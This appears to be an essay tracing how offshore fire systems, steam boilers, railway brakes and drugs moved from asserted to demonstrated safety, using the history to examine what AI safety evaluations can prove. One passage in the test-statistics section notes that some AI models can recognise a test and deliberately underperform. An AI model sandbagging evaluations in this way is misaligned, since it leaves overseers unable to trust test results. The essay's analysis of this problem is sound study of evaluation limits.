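# How safety-critical industries came to require proof that safety measures work, and what might bring AI developers to the same point

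## What it means to prove that a safety measure works

A rule can require the owner of an offshore oil platform to have pumps that spray seawater on fires. A stricter rule requires the owner to show an inspector that the pumps would start during a fire and deliver enough water, in the right places, to put it out. The difference matters because a platform can have pumps that do not start, as happened on Piper Alpha, where 167 people died in 1988. The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha* recounts that the pumps were on manual start to protect divers.

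A fire pump is a mitigation (also called a safety measure or, in AI, a safeguard), meaning a measure that should make a harm less likely or less severe. A maker asserts safety when it says that a mitigation exists or works and does not have to show evidence. It demonstrates safety when someone with the power to refuse must see evidence that the mitigation works well enough. Makers of boilers, drugs, aircraft, nuclear reactors and oil platforms all asserted safety for long periods before they had to demonstrate any of it. AI developers still mostly assert it.

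### Four claims about one pump

An owner who says "we have fire protection" may mean that a fire pump exists, that the builders installed it as designed, that it works under test, or that it lowers the risk enough in real use. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and evidence for one is only weak evidence for the next.

A photograph or an invoice is enough to show that the pump exists, but checking whether the builders followed the design takes a fairly intrusive inspection. Offshore Norge's *Recommended guidelines for water-based firefighting systems* (2002), written for Norway's oil industry, warn of welding rods, transport plugs and forgotten blind spades (plates that close off a pipe during work) inside fire-water pipes, where they can block the water even if the design is perfect.

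To show that the system works, somebody has to run it. The Norwegian guidelines recommend regular start tests and a yearly capacity test, in which engineers compare flow and pressure with the pump's established performance curve. In a full-scale test, the crew sends the full flow to the nozzles and checks the spray from each one. If fewer than 3% of the nozzles are clogged, the crew cleans them, looks for the cause and tests again. If more than 10% are clogged, the operator must clean, upgrade or replace equipment and consider halting production in that part of the platform. Another test, run at commissioning and after major conversions, covers the heaviest combined demand for water, because systems that work one at a time may not get enough water when they all run at once.

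None of this shows that the pump lowers the risk enough in a real fire, when an explosion may have cut the power or broken the pipe. Under the code for offshore fires from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), owners should write performance standards that cover four properties where appropriate: functionality (what the equipment must do), reliability (how dependably it does it), availability (how much of the time it is ready), and survivability (whether it still works after the accident has begun).

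Even equipment with all four properties can be designed for the wrong accident. *Offshore critical barrier identification; management of their continuing suitability and their verification* (Potter and Holroyd, 2017) describes the case of Interocean 2, a mobile rig that sank while under tow at around the time of Piper Alpha. The assessment of whether the rig would stay afloat when damaged assumed a collision with a ship, and it may have been correct for that case. Instead, the towline failed, and cargo shifted and sheared off deck vents that led to a very large space inside the rig.

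British regulators commonly judge whether risk has been reduced enough by the principle of "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under ALARP, the owner must keep reducing risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses the principle as a possible standard for AI. To apply it, the owner needs some idea of a measure's efficacy, the degree to which it produces its intended effect. The direct way to measure efficacy is to compare results with and without the measure. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, recommends running otherwise identical tests with the control switched on and switched off. Engineers can't set fire to two offshore platforms to make this comparison, so they usually have to estimate efficacy from tests of parts, calculations and past accidents.

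Claims that a safety measure works also go out of date. In 2024 Energy Voice reported that HSE had taken action against the oil company Repsol over its Fulmar A platform. The platform had imported gas for about two weeks that February while three sections of its fire-water network failed their standard of less than 5% blocked nozzles. The equipment was in place, but corrosion and marine growth had got into it.

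### Who must prove it, against what, and when

Evidence about safety is often missing or ambiguous, and the burden of proof determines who loses when it is. If the regulator bears the burden, the platform keeps producing until an inspector can show that its pumps are inadequate. If the owner bears it, the same inconclusive evidence about the pumps can keep the platform shut.

British offshore law now puts the burden of proof largely on the owner. *The offshore installations (prevention of fire and explosion, emergency response) regulations 1995*, a set of instructions from the regulator, HSE, to its inspectors, states that the owner must demonstrate that each performance standard is appropriate and achievable. The owner of a production platform must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting.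 The owner may not operate the platform until the authorities accept that argument.

Rules also differ in what they specify. A prescriptive rule specifies the equipment or procedure, while a goal-setting rule specifies the result and leaves the maker to show how to reach it. The British offshore fire regulations contain both kinds. They prescribe a flashing yellow sign for a general emergency and a flashing red one for toxic gas. For fire-fighting water, the accompanying code sets the goal of delivering the required quantity to the required place within the required time. The owner works out the figures and may rely on manual operation only where its own assessment justifies it.

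Prescriptive rules suit alarms, since workers who move between platforms should not have to learn new signals. Compliance is also easy to check, but an owner can comply with every rule and still have a dangerous platform. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, objected to rules that "impose solutions rather than objectives", as Vielvoye (1990) reported in the Oil & Gas Journal. He thought that they aged badly as technology advanced and that compliance could replace wider thinking about safety, though he still wanted detailed requirements in some areas. A prescriptive rule can also put the burden of proof on the maker, but the maker usually has to prove only that the required equipment is present and correctly installed.

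Goal-setting can also fail, because the owner drafts the standard by which others will judge it, and a regulator without enough expertise may accept a well-written document about a badly protected platform. Safety engineers call this "paper safety", and Feakins and colleagues fear that it could happen with safety cases for AI.

Safety systems also differ in when they require proof. Under pre-market approval, a maker may not sell a product until an authority approves it. Under a system of penalties after harm, the maker can sell without approval but must pay if a court or regulator establishes that the product caused the harm and that the maker is liable. Penalties let useful products reach people sooner and don't require an authority able to judge every design in advance. They work badly where harm is hard to trace to its cause or so large that the maker could never pay for it. Approval has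 the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It also depends heavily on the quality of the evidence, because the authority has to decide before the product has been widely used.

### What a run of clean tests proves

A clean record can be weak evidence of safety, though makers often point to one when asked for evidence. In one case that HSE cites to its inspectors, unguarded rollers crushed a worker's hand in a factory that had used the machinery since 1917 without an accident. The High Court of Justiciary in Scotland held that the rollers were dangerous and that the clean record was relevant but "did not go far".

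Statistics can measure how much a run of successful tests proves. Let p be the unknown chance that a pump fails to start, and n the number of test starts. If the tests are independent, the chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence after n successes is the value that makes this chance 0.05, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, this is about 3/n. So after 300 starts without a failure, the failure rate could still plausibly be 1%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications to use this rule, which they gave for series of more than 30 patients.

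*R-BED* states that the exact formula requires 29 clean trials to bring the bound below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Each tenfold reduction in the bound takes about ten times as many trials. The true rate may be far below this upper bound, but the trials cannot show that it is.

The number of tests needed rises quickly as the harm becomes rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two hypotheses, one of which puts the harm rate at half that of the other. This is roughly the position of a developer who says that a safeguard halves the risk. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, 138 clean tests double the odds in favour of the lower one. If the higher rate is 1 in 1,000, the same doubling takes about 1,400 tests. Below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 clean tests are not enough to double the odds.

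Making tests harsher works better than running more of them. Suppose an unsafe system would fail a trial 90% of the time and a safe one only 10% of the time. A single pass then raises the odds that the system is safe by a factor of nine. These figures are Kaur's hypothetical example, and the hard part in practice is finding the real ones. Passing even a very harsh trial is no evidence of safety if safe and unsafe systems fail it equally often.

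All of this arithmetic depends on two conditions. The tests must be independent of one another, and they must resemble real use.

Starting one pump 300 times in one week, with the same fuel and the same mechanic, is closer to one test than to 300, because the starts are not independent. Backup equipment has the same problem. Suppose each of two pumps fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 demands. If nobody knows how the failures are related, *R-BED* gives a safe bound that is still 1 in 100, because whatever stops one pump, such as a fouled seawater intake, may stop both.

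It can be hard to say what counts as one test. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) describes a check on an AI evaluation method that produced no false signals in 20 components, so the true rate could still be as high as 13.9%. Counting the same material as 54 smaller units lowers that upper bound to 5.4% without any new evidence. The same difficulty arises in several AI companies' reports of zero or near-zero failures, which *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined. An OpenAI figure came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted challenges, with 30 attempts at each, and Google's report on its Gemini model counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. None of these counts can simply be used as the number of tests when calculating a bound. A result reported as "0%", with no number of tests and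 no rounding rule, does not even establish that there were no failures.

Offshore fire-water systems show why tests need to resemble real use. Operators can test the valve that releases water to the nozzles by diverting the flow into a dump line, which keeps salt water out of the pipes beyond. Offshore Norge recommends fitting such a line. But the valve could pass that test hundreds of times while scale blocked every nozzle downstream. Full-scale tests send water through the nozzles, but they can damage the system. Step Change in Safety's *Offshore Deluge Systems* (2025), a notice to the offshore industry, describes carbon-steel systems that gave inconsistent results after decades of tests with raw seawater. Investigators found corrosion inside the pipes and scale that had broken loose.

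Unlike a pump, some AI models can recognise a test and deliberately underperform on it, as Kaur notes. A clean result may then show only how the model behaves when tested. The model's answers are also no longer independent of one another, because a single policy adopted by the model governs them all. A more ordinary failure is that a model learns to handle the particular questions in a test but not the danger behind them, so a reworded request gets through.

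### The questions for each industry

AI developers face all this now because they have begun to offer tests as grounds for release. The major companies publish safety evaluations before they deploy a new model, alongside frameworks that set out which safeguards they will apply. Kaur writes that regulators have started to treat the evaluations as the main empirical basis for oversight. But there is no agreed account of what the tests have to show. Feakins and colleagues point out that AI lacks the established standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements. They also object that much of the argument for releasing a model is that the developer looked for problems and found none, whereas an aircraft maker argues from design decisions made throughout development, with testing as one part of the case. That objection is strongest for rare catastrophes. Kaur audited eight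 test suites and found them adequate for common harms but roughly a thousand times too small for rare ones.

Other industries reached this point earlier, by different routes. Five questions make their histories comparable:

- What did makers assert before anyone required evidence? Often it was only that a device existed, or that nothing had gone wrong so far.
- What changed the rule? The trigger might be a disaster, but it might also be a lawsuit, an insurer's losses or a government that wanted the technology to succeed.
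- Who then bore the burden of proof, and who had the power to refuse?
- What counted as proof? An inspection, a clinical trial, a strength test and a calculated failure rate support different claims about the same mitigation, and each can meet or miss the conditions of independence and resemblance to real use.
- Did existing products have to pass? The British offshore fire rules cover old platforms as well as new ones. A rule that exempts whatever is already in service can leave most of the danger where it was for decades.

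## Steam boilers and the first insurers' inspections, 1830–1915

A steam boiler is a closed metal vessel holding water well above its normal boiling point. If a plate tears, the pressure drops, part of the water flashes into steam, and the steam rips the rest of the boiler open. Marten's *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* compares the force in each cubic foot of water at 60 pounds per square inch to that of a pound of gunpowder.

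For the first decades of steam power, British and American owners could run almost any boiler they liked. In 1817, after a fatal explosion in London, a parliamentary committee recommended inspections, pressure tests and two safety valves on each boiler. Yet in an 1863 letter, included in a biography on Electric Scotland, the engineer William Fairbairn wrote that English law still left every man free to make any boiler he pleased, as long as he answered for the results. American opponents of regulation appealed to property rights and trusted owners to be careful out of self-interest.

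When boilers burst, owners and makers usually blamed the attendant for letting the water run low. Others blamed electricity, magnetism or explosive gases. If the attendant was at fault, or the cause was a mystery, nobody had to ask whether the boiler had been strong enough. Marten, the chief engineer of a boiler insurer, collected records of 1,046 explosions up to 1866 and assigned a cause to 649 of them. Low water accounted for at most 114. Worn or corroded plates, excessive pressure, faulty construction and weak internal tubes each accounted for more.

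### The Franklin Institute's experiments

In 1830 the steamboat Helen McGregor exploded near Memphis and killed about 60 people. The House of Representatives told the Treasury Secretary to investigate, and he paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to run experiments. Historians consider this payment the first federal grant for scientific research (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*). Between 1831 and 1836 a team under Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy, tested rival explanations for boiler explosions, in some cases by blowing up boilers in a quarry.

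The team showed that water in a boiler did not split into hydrogen and oxygen, which one popular theory blamed for explosions. It also found that pumping water into a boiler full of very hot steam lowered the pressure, and that pumping in more water lowered it further. Another popular theory had held that the water would flash into vapour and burst the boiler.

The team also showed that a boiler could explode without a sudden rise in pressure. Even a working safety valve, which lets steam out once the pressure passes a set level, gives no protection if corroded iron fails at the ordinary working pressure.

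Another device, the fusible plug, is a piece of soft metal set in the boiler below the safe water level, where water normally keeps it cool. If the level drops, the fire melts the plug, and the escaping steam lowers the pressure and warns the engineer. The Institute made recommendations on the alloys for these plugs and the quality of boiler iron, and criticised the hand-operated taps that engineers used to check the water level.

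Few people on the rivers read any of this. The Institute serialised the report in its journal but printed only 500 separate copies. Long extracts reached a wider public in 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents included them in his own report and had 10,000 copies printed.

### The steamboat laws of 1838 and 1852

Congress passed its first boiler law after the steamboat Moselle exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838 and killed 151 people. Federal judges appointed local inspectors, who had to examine each boiler twice a year, but the law did not say what they should look for. The inspector's only income from the job was the $5 the owner paid for each inspection. Many inspections were careless and some were fraudulent.

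The 1838 law also changed the burden of proof by requiring courts to treat an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the steamboat's owner could show otherwise. In principle this gave owners a strong incentive to prevent explosions, but victims brought few suits, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

The 1852 law relied much more on checks before an accident. It created a federal inspection service at the government's expense and required a yearly hydrostatic test, in which inspectors filled the boiler with water and pumped it up to one and a half times its working pressure. The law capped the working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch and required stamped iron plate, an adequate water supply and safety valves, one of them in a locked case so that the crew could not tamper with it. According to a chronology in Farm Collector, fusible plugs became compulsory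 that year. Inspectors could order changes at any time and licensed engineers and pilots. In return, owners persuaded Congress to drop the rule that an explosion was evidence of negligence. Boats that carried no passengers stayed under the older system for many years.

To test whether the laws worked, Langlois and colleagues estimated how far people travelled on the western rivers each year. Their yearly figures average about 44 explosions per billion person-miles in 1825–29, 8 in 1848–52 and 2.4 in 1853–57, so travel had become much safer before the second law. But traffic grew about fortyfold between 1825 and 1852, and the same estimates imply that explosions rose from 4 to 16 a year, so newspapers could report more disasters even as travel became safer per mile.

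After allowing for the existing trend, the age of the fleet and crowding, Langlois and colleagues found no effect from the 1838 law, but for the 1852 law they found a drop in the explosion rate that works out at about 65%. When they tested for a break in 1848 or 1850 instead, the effect was not statistically significant, which supports the view that the 1852 law caused the drop. But other changes came at nearly the same time. Independently driven boiler pumps spread in the years just before 1852. Traditional pumps ran off the main shaft and stopped whenever the boat did, which is one reason why so many boilers exploded at or near docks. The statistics cannot fully separate the effect of the new pumps from that of the law.

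The paper suggests that government research may have saved more lives than government rules. That is possible, but the statistical model includes no measure of research, so there is better evidence that the 1852 law saved lives. Even with the law in force, a boiler explosion destroyed the *Sultana* on the Mississippi in 1865 and killed more than 1,000 people.

### An inspector with money at stake

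The steamboat laws did not cover factory boilers. In Manchester, Fairbairn and a group of mill owners set up an association in 1855 to inspect its members' boilers, partly to save lives and partly, as he admitted, to avoid government intervention. It later guaranteed each boiler it approved against up to £300 of damage, mainly as a pledge that its inspections were reliable.

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the same idea to the United States in 1866. Its founders hoped that insurance would give owners a reason to accept inspection and the company a reason to inspect well, according to *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*, published by Munich Re, the company's present owner. An inspector examined the outside of the boiler and, where he could, the inside, and listed its defects. The company insured the boiler only after the owner had put it in good repair.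 It then kept inspecting while the policy ran and paid if the boiler exploded. Hartford could therefore lose the value of the policy if its inspector missed a crack, whereas an inspector under the 1838 law earned his $5 either way.

In an example of early prices from Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a plant with two boilers might buy $4,000 of cover for $40 a year. By about 1916, when Fitch was writing, insurers spent roughly half of all premiums on inspection. At that rate, a $40 policy left $20 a year for everything else, so an insurer could afford at most one total loss a year for every 200 such policies. Insurers had to keep explosions rare to stay in business, and Fitch warned that those who cut spending on inspection would probably lose more in claims.

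In February 1869, Hartford's inspectors examined 332 boilers and found 226 defects, 26 of them dangerous, according to the company's report printed in Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*. Twenty-two safety valves were overloaded, and three of these no longer worked. Four boilers were beyond repair, and their owners were replacing them. One inspector's hammer went through a corroded plate when he tapped it.

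Hartford added that it had found many similar cases in places where the law already required a yearly inspection. State and city inspectors applied only the pressure test, which could miss internal corrosion. Marten also knew of dangerously corroded old boilers that had passed at double their working pressure. Both had inspections to sell, but their objection is physically sound. A short test with water can show that a boiler is strong enough today, but not how much longer its plates will last under heat, chemical attack and changing pressure.

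### Did insured boilers explode less often?

Fairbairn claimed in 1863 that the Manchester association had an average of about 1,600 boilers under inspection and that only three had suffered accidents in eight years. That is about one accident a year for every 4,300 boilers. He gave no comparable rate for uninspected boilers. Lavington Fletcher, the association's chief engineer, later put the national total at about fifty explosions a year, but converting that to a rate requires the number of boilers in the country.

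The claim depends on how many boilers Britain had. At the association's rate, fifty explosions a year would correspond to about 213,000 boilers. If Britain had fewer than that, its other boilers were more dangerous on average than the association's. But the association's rate is based on only three accidents, so its true rate could plausibly have been almost three times as high, which would lower the threshold to about 73,000 boilers.

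Selection could explain part of any gap between insured and uninsured boilers. Careful owners were probably more likely to join, and an insurer that turned away the worst boilers would have had a good record even if its later inspections achieved nothing. Insured and uninsured boilers also did different work. Fitch noted that railway locomotives had very heavy losses and mostly ran without insurance.

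Refusing to insure bad boilers could also reduce risk, if the owner responded by repairing or replacing them. If he ran a refused boiler uninsured, the insurer's accident rate improved but his workers were no safer. Cases where an inspector found a nearly perforated plate and the owner replaced it are therefore better evidence of reduced risk than the comparison of accident rates, although we can't tell from them how many explosions the inspections prevented.

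### Brockton and the boiler code

On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. Part of the factory collapsed and caught fire, and 58 people died. *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), published in Hartford's own journal, The Locomotive, reports that insurers had covered and inspected the boiler since its construction in 1891. An inspector had examined the inside less than three months before the explosion, found no defects and declared the boiler perfectly safe. The factory then left it idle until the day before the explosion.

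The fusible plug had not melted, so low water was not the cause. The boiler had failed at a lap joint, where two overlapping plates were riveted together. A crack in such a joint starts on the hidden face between the plates. It can run deep along the seam before it breaks through anywhere, and until then there may be no leak or other visible sign.

Five boiler experts told the inquest that no known test could find a crack of this kind. All five were inspectors, two for the state and three for insurance companies, and so had a professional interest in that conclusion. The district attorney accepted their account and found nobody criminally responsible. He said moral responsibility lay with whoever had devised the lap-joint boiler.

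The remaining remedy for cracks that inspectors could not find was to change how makers built boilers. After another accident in 1906, a five-member Board of Boiler Rules wrote a short set of rules that the Massachusetts legislature endorsed, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). The rules limited boiler pressures, with a maximum of 25 pounds per square inch for cast iron, and set requirements for plugs and rivets. ASME produced its first national boiler code in 1914. ASME could not make law, so the code bound makers only where a state, an insurer or a customer demanded it. Both sets of rules were mostly prescriptive and applied the lessons of past explosions to new boilers.

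### Electrical goods and railway brakes

Fire insurers faced a similar problem with electricity. Trout recounts in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that property insurers paid to develop standards and certificates for electrical equipment. The best-known result was Underwriters Laboratories, which the engineer William Merrill started in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical goods for fire insurers. While Hartford examined each boiler where it stood, a laboratory could test a sample of a wire or switch before the product was installed in thousands of buildings. The result applied to the rest only if the factory kept making them the same way.

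British railways provide an example of good test results that nobody had the power to act on. In 1875 a royal commission arranged trials near Newark in which railway companies ran trains with rival brakes. Continuous brakes, which work on every carriage, stopped trains in far less distance than the hand brakes then in common use. Parliament did not make continuous brakes compulsory, and the companies continued to choose their own brakes.

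In June 1889 an overloaded excursion train stalled on a hill near Armagh, in Ireland, and the crew divided it to take the front part on first. Its continuous brakes worked only on carriages connected to the engine, so the rear carriages rolled back into the following train, and about 80 people died. Within three months Parliament passed a law allowing the Board of Trade to order passenger railways to fit automatic brakes, which come on by themselves if a train separates. Engineers already knew how to build such brakes at the time of the 1875 trials.

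### When insurers could demand evidence

Boiler explosions were frequent enough that an insurer could learn within a few years which faults mattered and whether its prices were too low. Explosions killed 617 people in Britain between 1864 and 1874, according to the Science Museum Group's *Manchester Steam Users Association*. In the United States, Hartford counted 170 explosions and 259 deaths in 1880, according to Scientific American's 1881 article *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*.

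The insurer's loss on each boiler was also limited, because early policies covered a fixed sum per boiler, which for a long time was usually about $5,000. The Brockton explosion caused roughly $250,000 of property damage. By about 1916 a single policy might cover several hundred thousand dollars, and Fitch thought predicting the largest losses was like predicting earthquakes. The best protection he could suggest was good inspection.

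Inspection was worth paying for because someone who knew where to look could see most causes of explosions. Marten blamed 95 of the 219 British explosions he recorded between 1866 and 1870 on faults of construction or repair, 62 on faults that only periodic examination would reveal, and 54 on faults that a careful attendant should have prevented. He believed regular examination would have caught nearly all of them. An insurer that cannot see or limit a risk in this way may exclude it from coverage, as many American insurers are preparing to do with AI, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

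Even for boilers, insurers had limited power, because they could refuse a policy but could not stop the owner from running the boiler. The Manchester association learned this when owners who had not joined kept running old and dangerous boilers. Its founders had created the association to keep the government away, but from 1869 it petitioned the Home Secretary for an official investigation of every explosion, and by 1875 it wanted the investigators to have the power to prosecute.

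## Drugs: from safety to proof of effect, 1938 to today

The United States government gained the power to keep new medicines out of use, a power that boiler insurers had lacked. Since 1938 a company has had to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that oversees medicines, evidence that a new drug is safe before selling it. Since 1962 it has also had to show that the drug works. Congress added this requirement after a sedative that did make people sleep also caused severe birth defects.

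### False cures after 1906

The first national drug law, the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, dealt mainly with adulterated products and a few points of labelling. Makers generally did not have to list a drug's ingredients, and the government struggled to prosecute false claims of cure, as FDA historian John Swann explains in the agency's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. One obstacle was a 1911 Supreme Court ruling in a case about tablets called Dr. Johnson's Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer. The Court held that the law banned false statements about what a medicine contained, but not about what it could cure.

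Congress responded in 1912 by banning "false and fraudulent" claims of cure. Because of the word "fraudulent", prosecutors had to prove that the seller meant to deceive, so a seller who sincerely believed in a useless remedy could go on selling it.

In 1937, US companies did not have to test a drug before selling it. That year the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a useful drug against infections, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a chemical relative of antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's taste and colour but not whether it was poisonous, although a basic search of the literature would have turned up serious problems with the solvent. The product, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people. FDA could seize the stock only because the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, and it contained none.

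Bills to replace the 1906 law had been stuck in Congress for years. After the deaths, Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required a company to submit an application to FDA with evidence of a new drug's safety before marketing it. The application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened, so a company could market a drug even if FDA had been too slow or too busy to examine the evidence.

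The 1938 Act did not require a drug to work. According to FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, the agency sometimes asked for proof anyway when a company claimed its drug treated a deadly condition that already had an effective treatment. FDA reasoned that using an ineffective drug in place of a proven one was unsafe. It could not easily make that argument about an ineffective drug for a minor complaint such as tiredness.

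### Hearings on prices, and a bill in trouble

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee, who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, opened hearings on the drug industry in 1959 because he thought its prices were too high. At first he wanted to lower them by changing patent law. Then a former drug company executive, while complaining about misleading advertisements, told the senators that some of the products didn't work.

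The hearings also showed how companies used evidence in their advertising. One advertisement for a nitroglycerin product cited an article in the Journal of the American Medical Association that praised nitroglycerin, but the article was about a different dosage form. The form can matter a great deal, because a nitroglycerin tablet that dissolves under the tongue acts quite differently in the body from one that the patient swallows.

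Kefauver introduced a bill in 1961 that combined measures on prices with stronger FDA control over drug studies. The industry, the American Medical Association, many medical researchers and some members of Kefauver's own party opposed it. The White House did not support it at first, and in the first half of 1962 the bill was still short of votes.

### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal introduced thalidomide in 1956 as a sedative. It seemed almost impossible to overdose on, unlike the older phenobarbital, and doctors found that it also relieved morning sickness. Companies were soon selling it in more than 40 countries. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in the United States, and FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had just joined the agency.

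Kelsey thought Merrell's evidence was closer to testimonials than to rigorous clinical research. It also lacked data on long-term toxicity, which mattered because people may take a sedative for months. She returned the application as incomplete before the 60 days ran out. Merrell pressed her for approval and went to her superiors, who backed her. Early in 1961 she learned from a British medical journal that thalidomide could damage the nerves in the arms and legs. During the war she had studied how drugs cross the placenta, and she now asked for evidence that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy.

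In late 1961, a paediatrician in Germany and a gynaecologist in Australia independently linked thalidomide to babies born with hands growing directly from their shoulders or feet from their hips. The FDA's historian puts the worldwide total at 8,000 to 10,000 cases, plus an unknown number of stillbirths. Merrell formally withdrew its application in March 1962.

Thalidomide also injured about 17 babies in the United States, although FDA had not approved it. Companies could give out unapproved drugs for research, and Merrell had sent thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors, who gave it to between 15,000 and 20,000 patients, including over 600 pregnant women. FDA had assumed that the study involved a few dozen doctors. Roughly ten of the injured babies were exposed through Merrell's supposed research, and the rest through pills that their parents had brought from abroad.

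American newspapers barely covered any of this until Kefauver and his staff leaked the story of Kelsey's refusal to the Washington Post, which ran it on the front page in July 1962. Congress then passed the bill, and President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments that October. The final law kept the requirement to prove efficacy but not the price controls, which had been Kefauver's original purpose.

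Thalidomide is an odd argument for requiring proof that drugs work. It was an effective sedative, and a well-run trial in adults with insomnia would have confirmed this while revealing nothing about its effects on a fetus. Kelsey had kept it off the market using the 1938 safety law. Other parts of the 1962 law addressed the disaster much more directly. Patients in drug studies now had to give informed consent, with some exceptions, and FDA could supervise the studies more closely. Companies had to report adverse events promptly. Most importantly, a new drug now needed FDA's explicit approval, and FDA had 180 days to review the application, as Clarke explains in *50 Years Ago*. Under the old system, thalidomide could have gone on sale if Kelsey had missed a deadline.

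The efficacy clause became law mainly because a senator had already put it in a bill when the public became angry about something else. If the leak had come in 1958, before the hearings, Congress might well have tightened the safety rules without requiring proof of efficacy.

### The test in the 1962 law

The law required FDA to refuse any new drug that lacked "substantial evidence" of effectiveness. In much of American administrative law, that phrase sets a fairly low standard, requiring only enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept a conclusion. Congress set a stricter standard for drugs by specifying what kind of evidence would count. FDA's 2026 draft guidance for drug companies, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*, reprints the definition, and almost every phrase in it has mattered since.

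The evidence must consist of "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations". Sales, users' testimonials and a good theory of why the drug should work therefore don't qualify. Some of the studies must involve patients, and FDA generally took the plural "investigations" to mean at least two.

The studies must be carried out by "experts qualified by scientific training and experience" to evaluate the drug, and such experts must be able to conclude "fairly and responsibly" from those studies that it works. This leaves the question to people who know how to judge a trial, whereas the 1906 law had left it to a jury deciding whether a salesman was lying. The standard does not require certainty or agreement among all experts.

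The experts must conclude that the drug will have "the effect it purports or is represented to have". The company's own claim therefore sets the standard, and a company that claims less has less to prove. It does not have to show that its drug works better than those already on sale. The drug must also have this effect under the conditions of use on its label, so a trial at one dose in young men does not automatically support a different dose in elderly women.

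Before approving a drug, FDA must find it safe for its intended use as well as effective. Every drug has side effects, so finding a drug safe means judging whether its benefits outweigh its risks. A riskier drug may need a larger and more certain benefit.

### What makes a trial controlled

Congress did not define "adequate and well-controlled", so FDA defined it in regulations issued in 1970. A court had struck down a first version because of the procedure FDA had used to make it. The regulations are meant to separate a drug's effect from other reasons a patient might seem to improve, such as spontaneous changes in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation.

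Suppose a doctor gives a new pill to 100 people with colds. Nearly all of them recover within two weeks, as they would have anyway. Some feel better just because they have taken something. The doctor hopes the pill works and records a few doubtful cases as cures. The results can therefore look excellent even if the pill contains no active ingredient.

A controlled trial deals with this by comparing similar people who do and do not get the drug. Researchers usually assign patients at random, so that the healthier ones don't all end up in one group. In a blinded trial, neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug. The researchers also decide beforehand what they will measure and how they will analyse it, because anyone who tries enough analyses afterwards will find one that makes the drug look effective. Engineers can rarely test efficacy this directly.

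Besides a placebo, the regulations accept comparisons with no treatment, another dose, an existing drug or past patients. Some of these support weaker conclusions. If a new drug does about as well as an old one in a trial, for instance, either both drugs worked or neither did. The result is convincing only if earlier trials showed a large and consistent benefit from the old drug in similar patients. Comparisons with past patients are riskier still, since those patients may have been sicker or had worse general care. FDA may accept them when the normal course of the disease is well known and the benefit is too large for bias to explain.

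A well-designed trial can still give unreliable results if it is badly run. If many patients drop out, those who remain may be the ones who were doing well. If a drug has an obvious side effect, patients can guess that they are taking it, which may affect how hard they try when a researcher measures how far they can walk in six minutes. FDA gives both as examples of randomised, placebo-controlled trials that might not count towards substantial evidence at all.

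### The drugs already on sale

From 1938 to 1962, FDA reviewed new drugs only for safety. About 4,000 of those drugs were still on the market in 1962. The new law applied to them too, so FDA had to find out which ones worked.

In June 1966 the FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences to make a first assessment. The Academy set up 30 panels of six experts each. Over three years they reviewed the evidence companies had submitted for some 3,400 formulations with 16,000 approved uses, or more than 500 uses per panel. For each use, a panel could rate a drug effective, probably effective, possibly effective or ineffective. It could also answer "effective, but", followed by a reservation, or "ineffective as a fixed combination", which meant that combining the drugs had no proven advantage.

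According to FDA, only 12% of the drugs were graded "effective" for every claim their makers made, and 40% of the uses were graded below "effective." Many of the lower grades reflected missing evidence more than evidence of failure, so a drug rated "possibly effective" might have worked well. But the company now bore the burden of proof and had to find better evidence or give up the claim.

FDA then had to turn the grades into decisions, a process called Drug Efficacy Study Implementation, or DESI. Companies sent in more data, asked for hearings and went to court. FDA moved so slowly that the American Public Health Association sued it, and in 1972 a federal judge ordered it to keep to a timetable. By 1984 FDA had finished 98% of the work and reduced the grades to "effective" and "ineffective". About a third of the drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 were ineffective by this standard.

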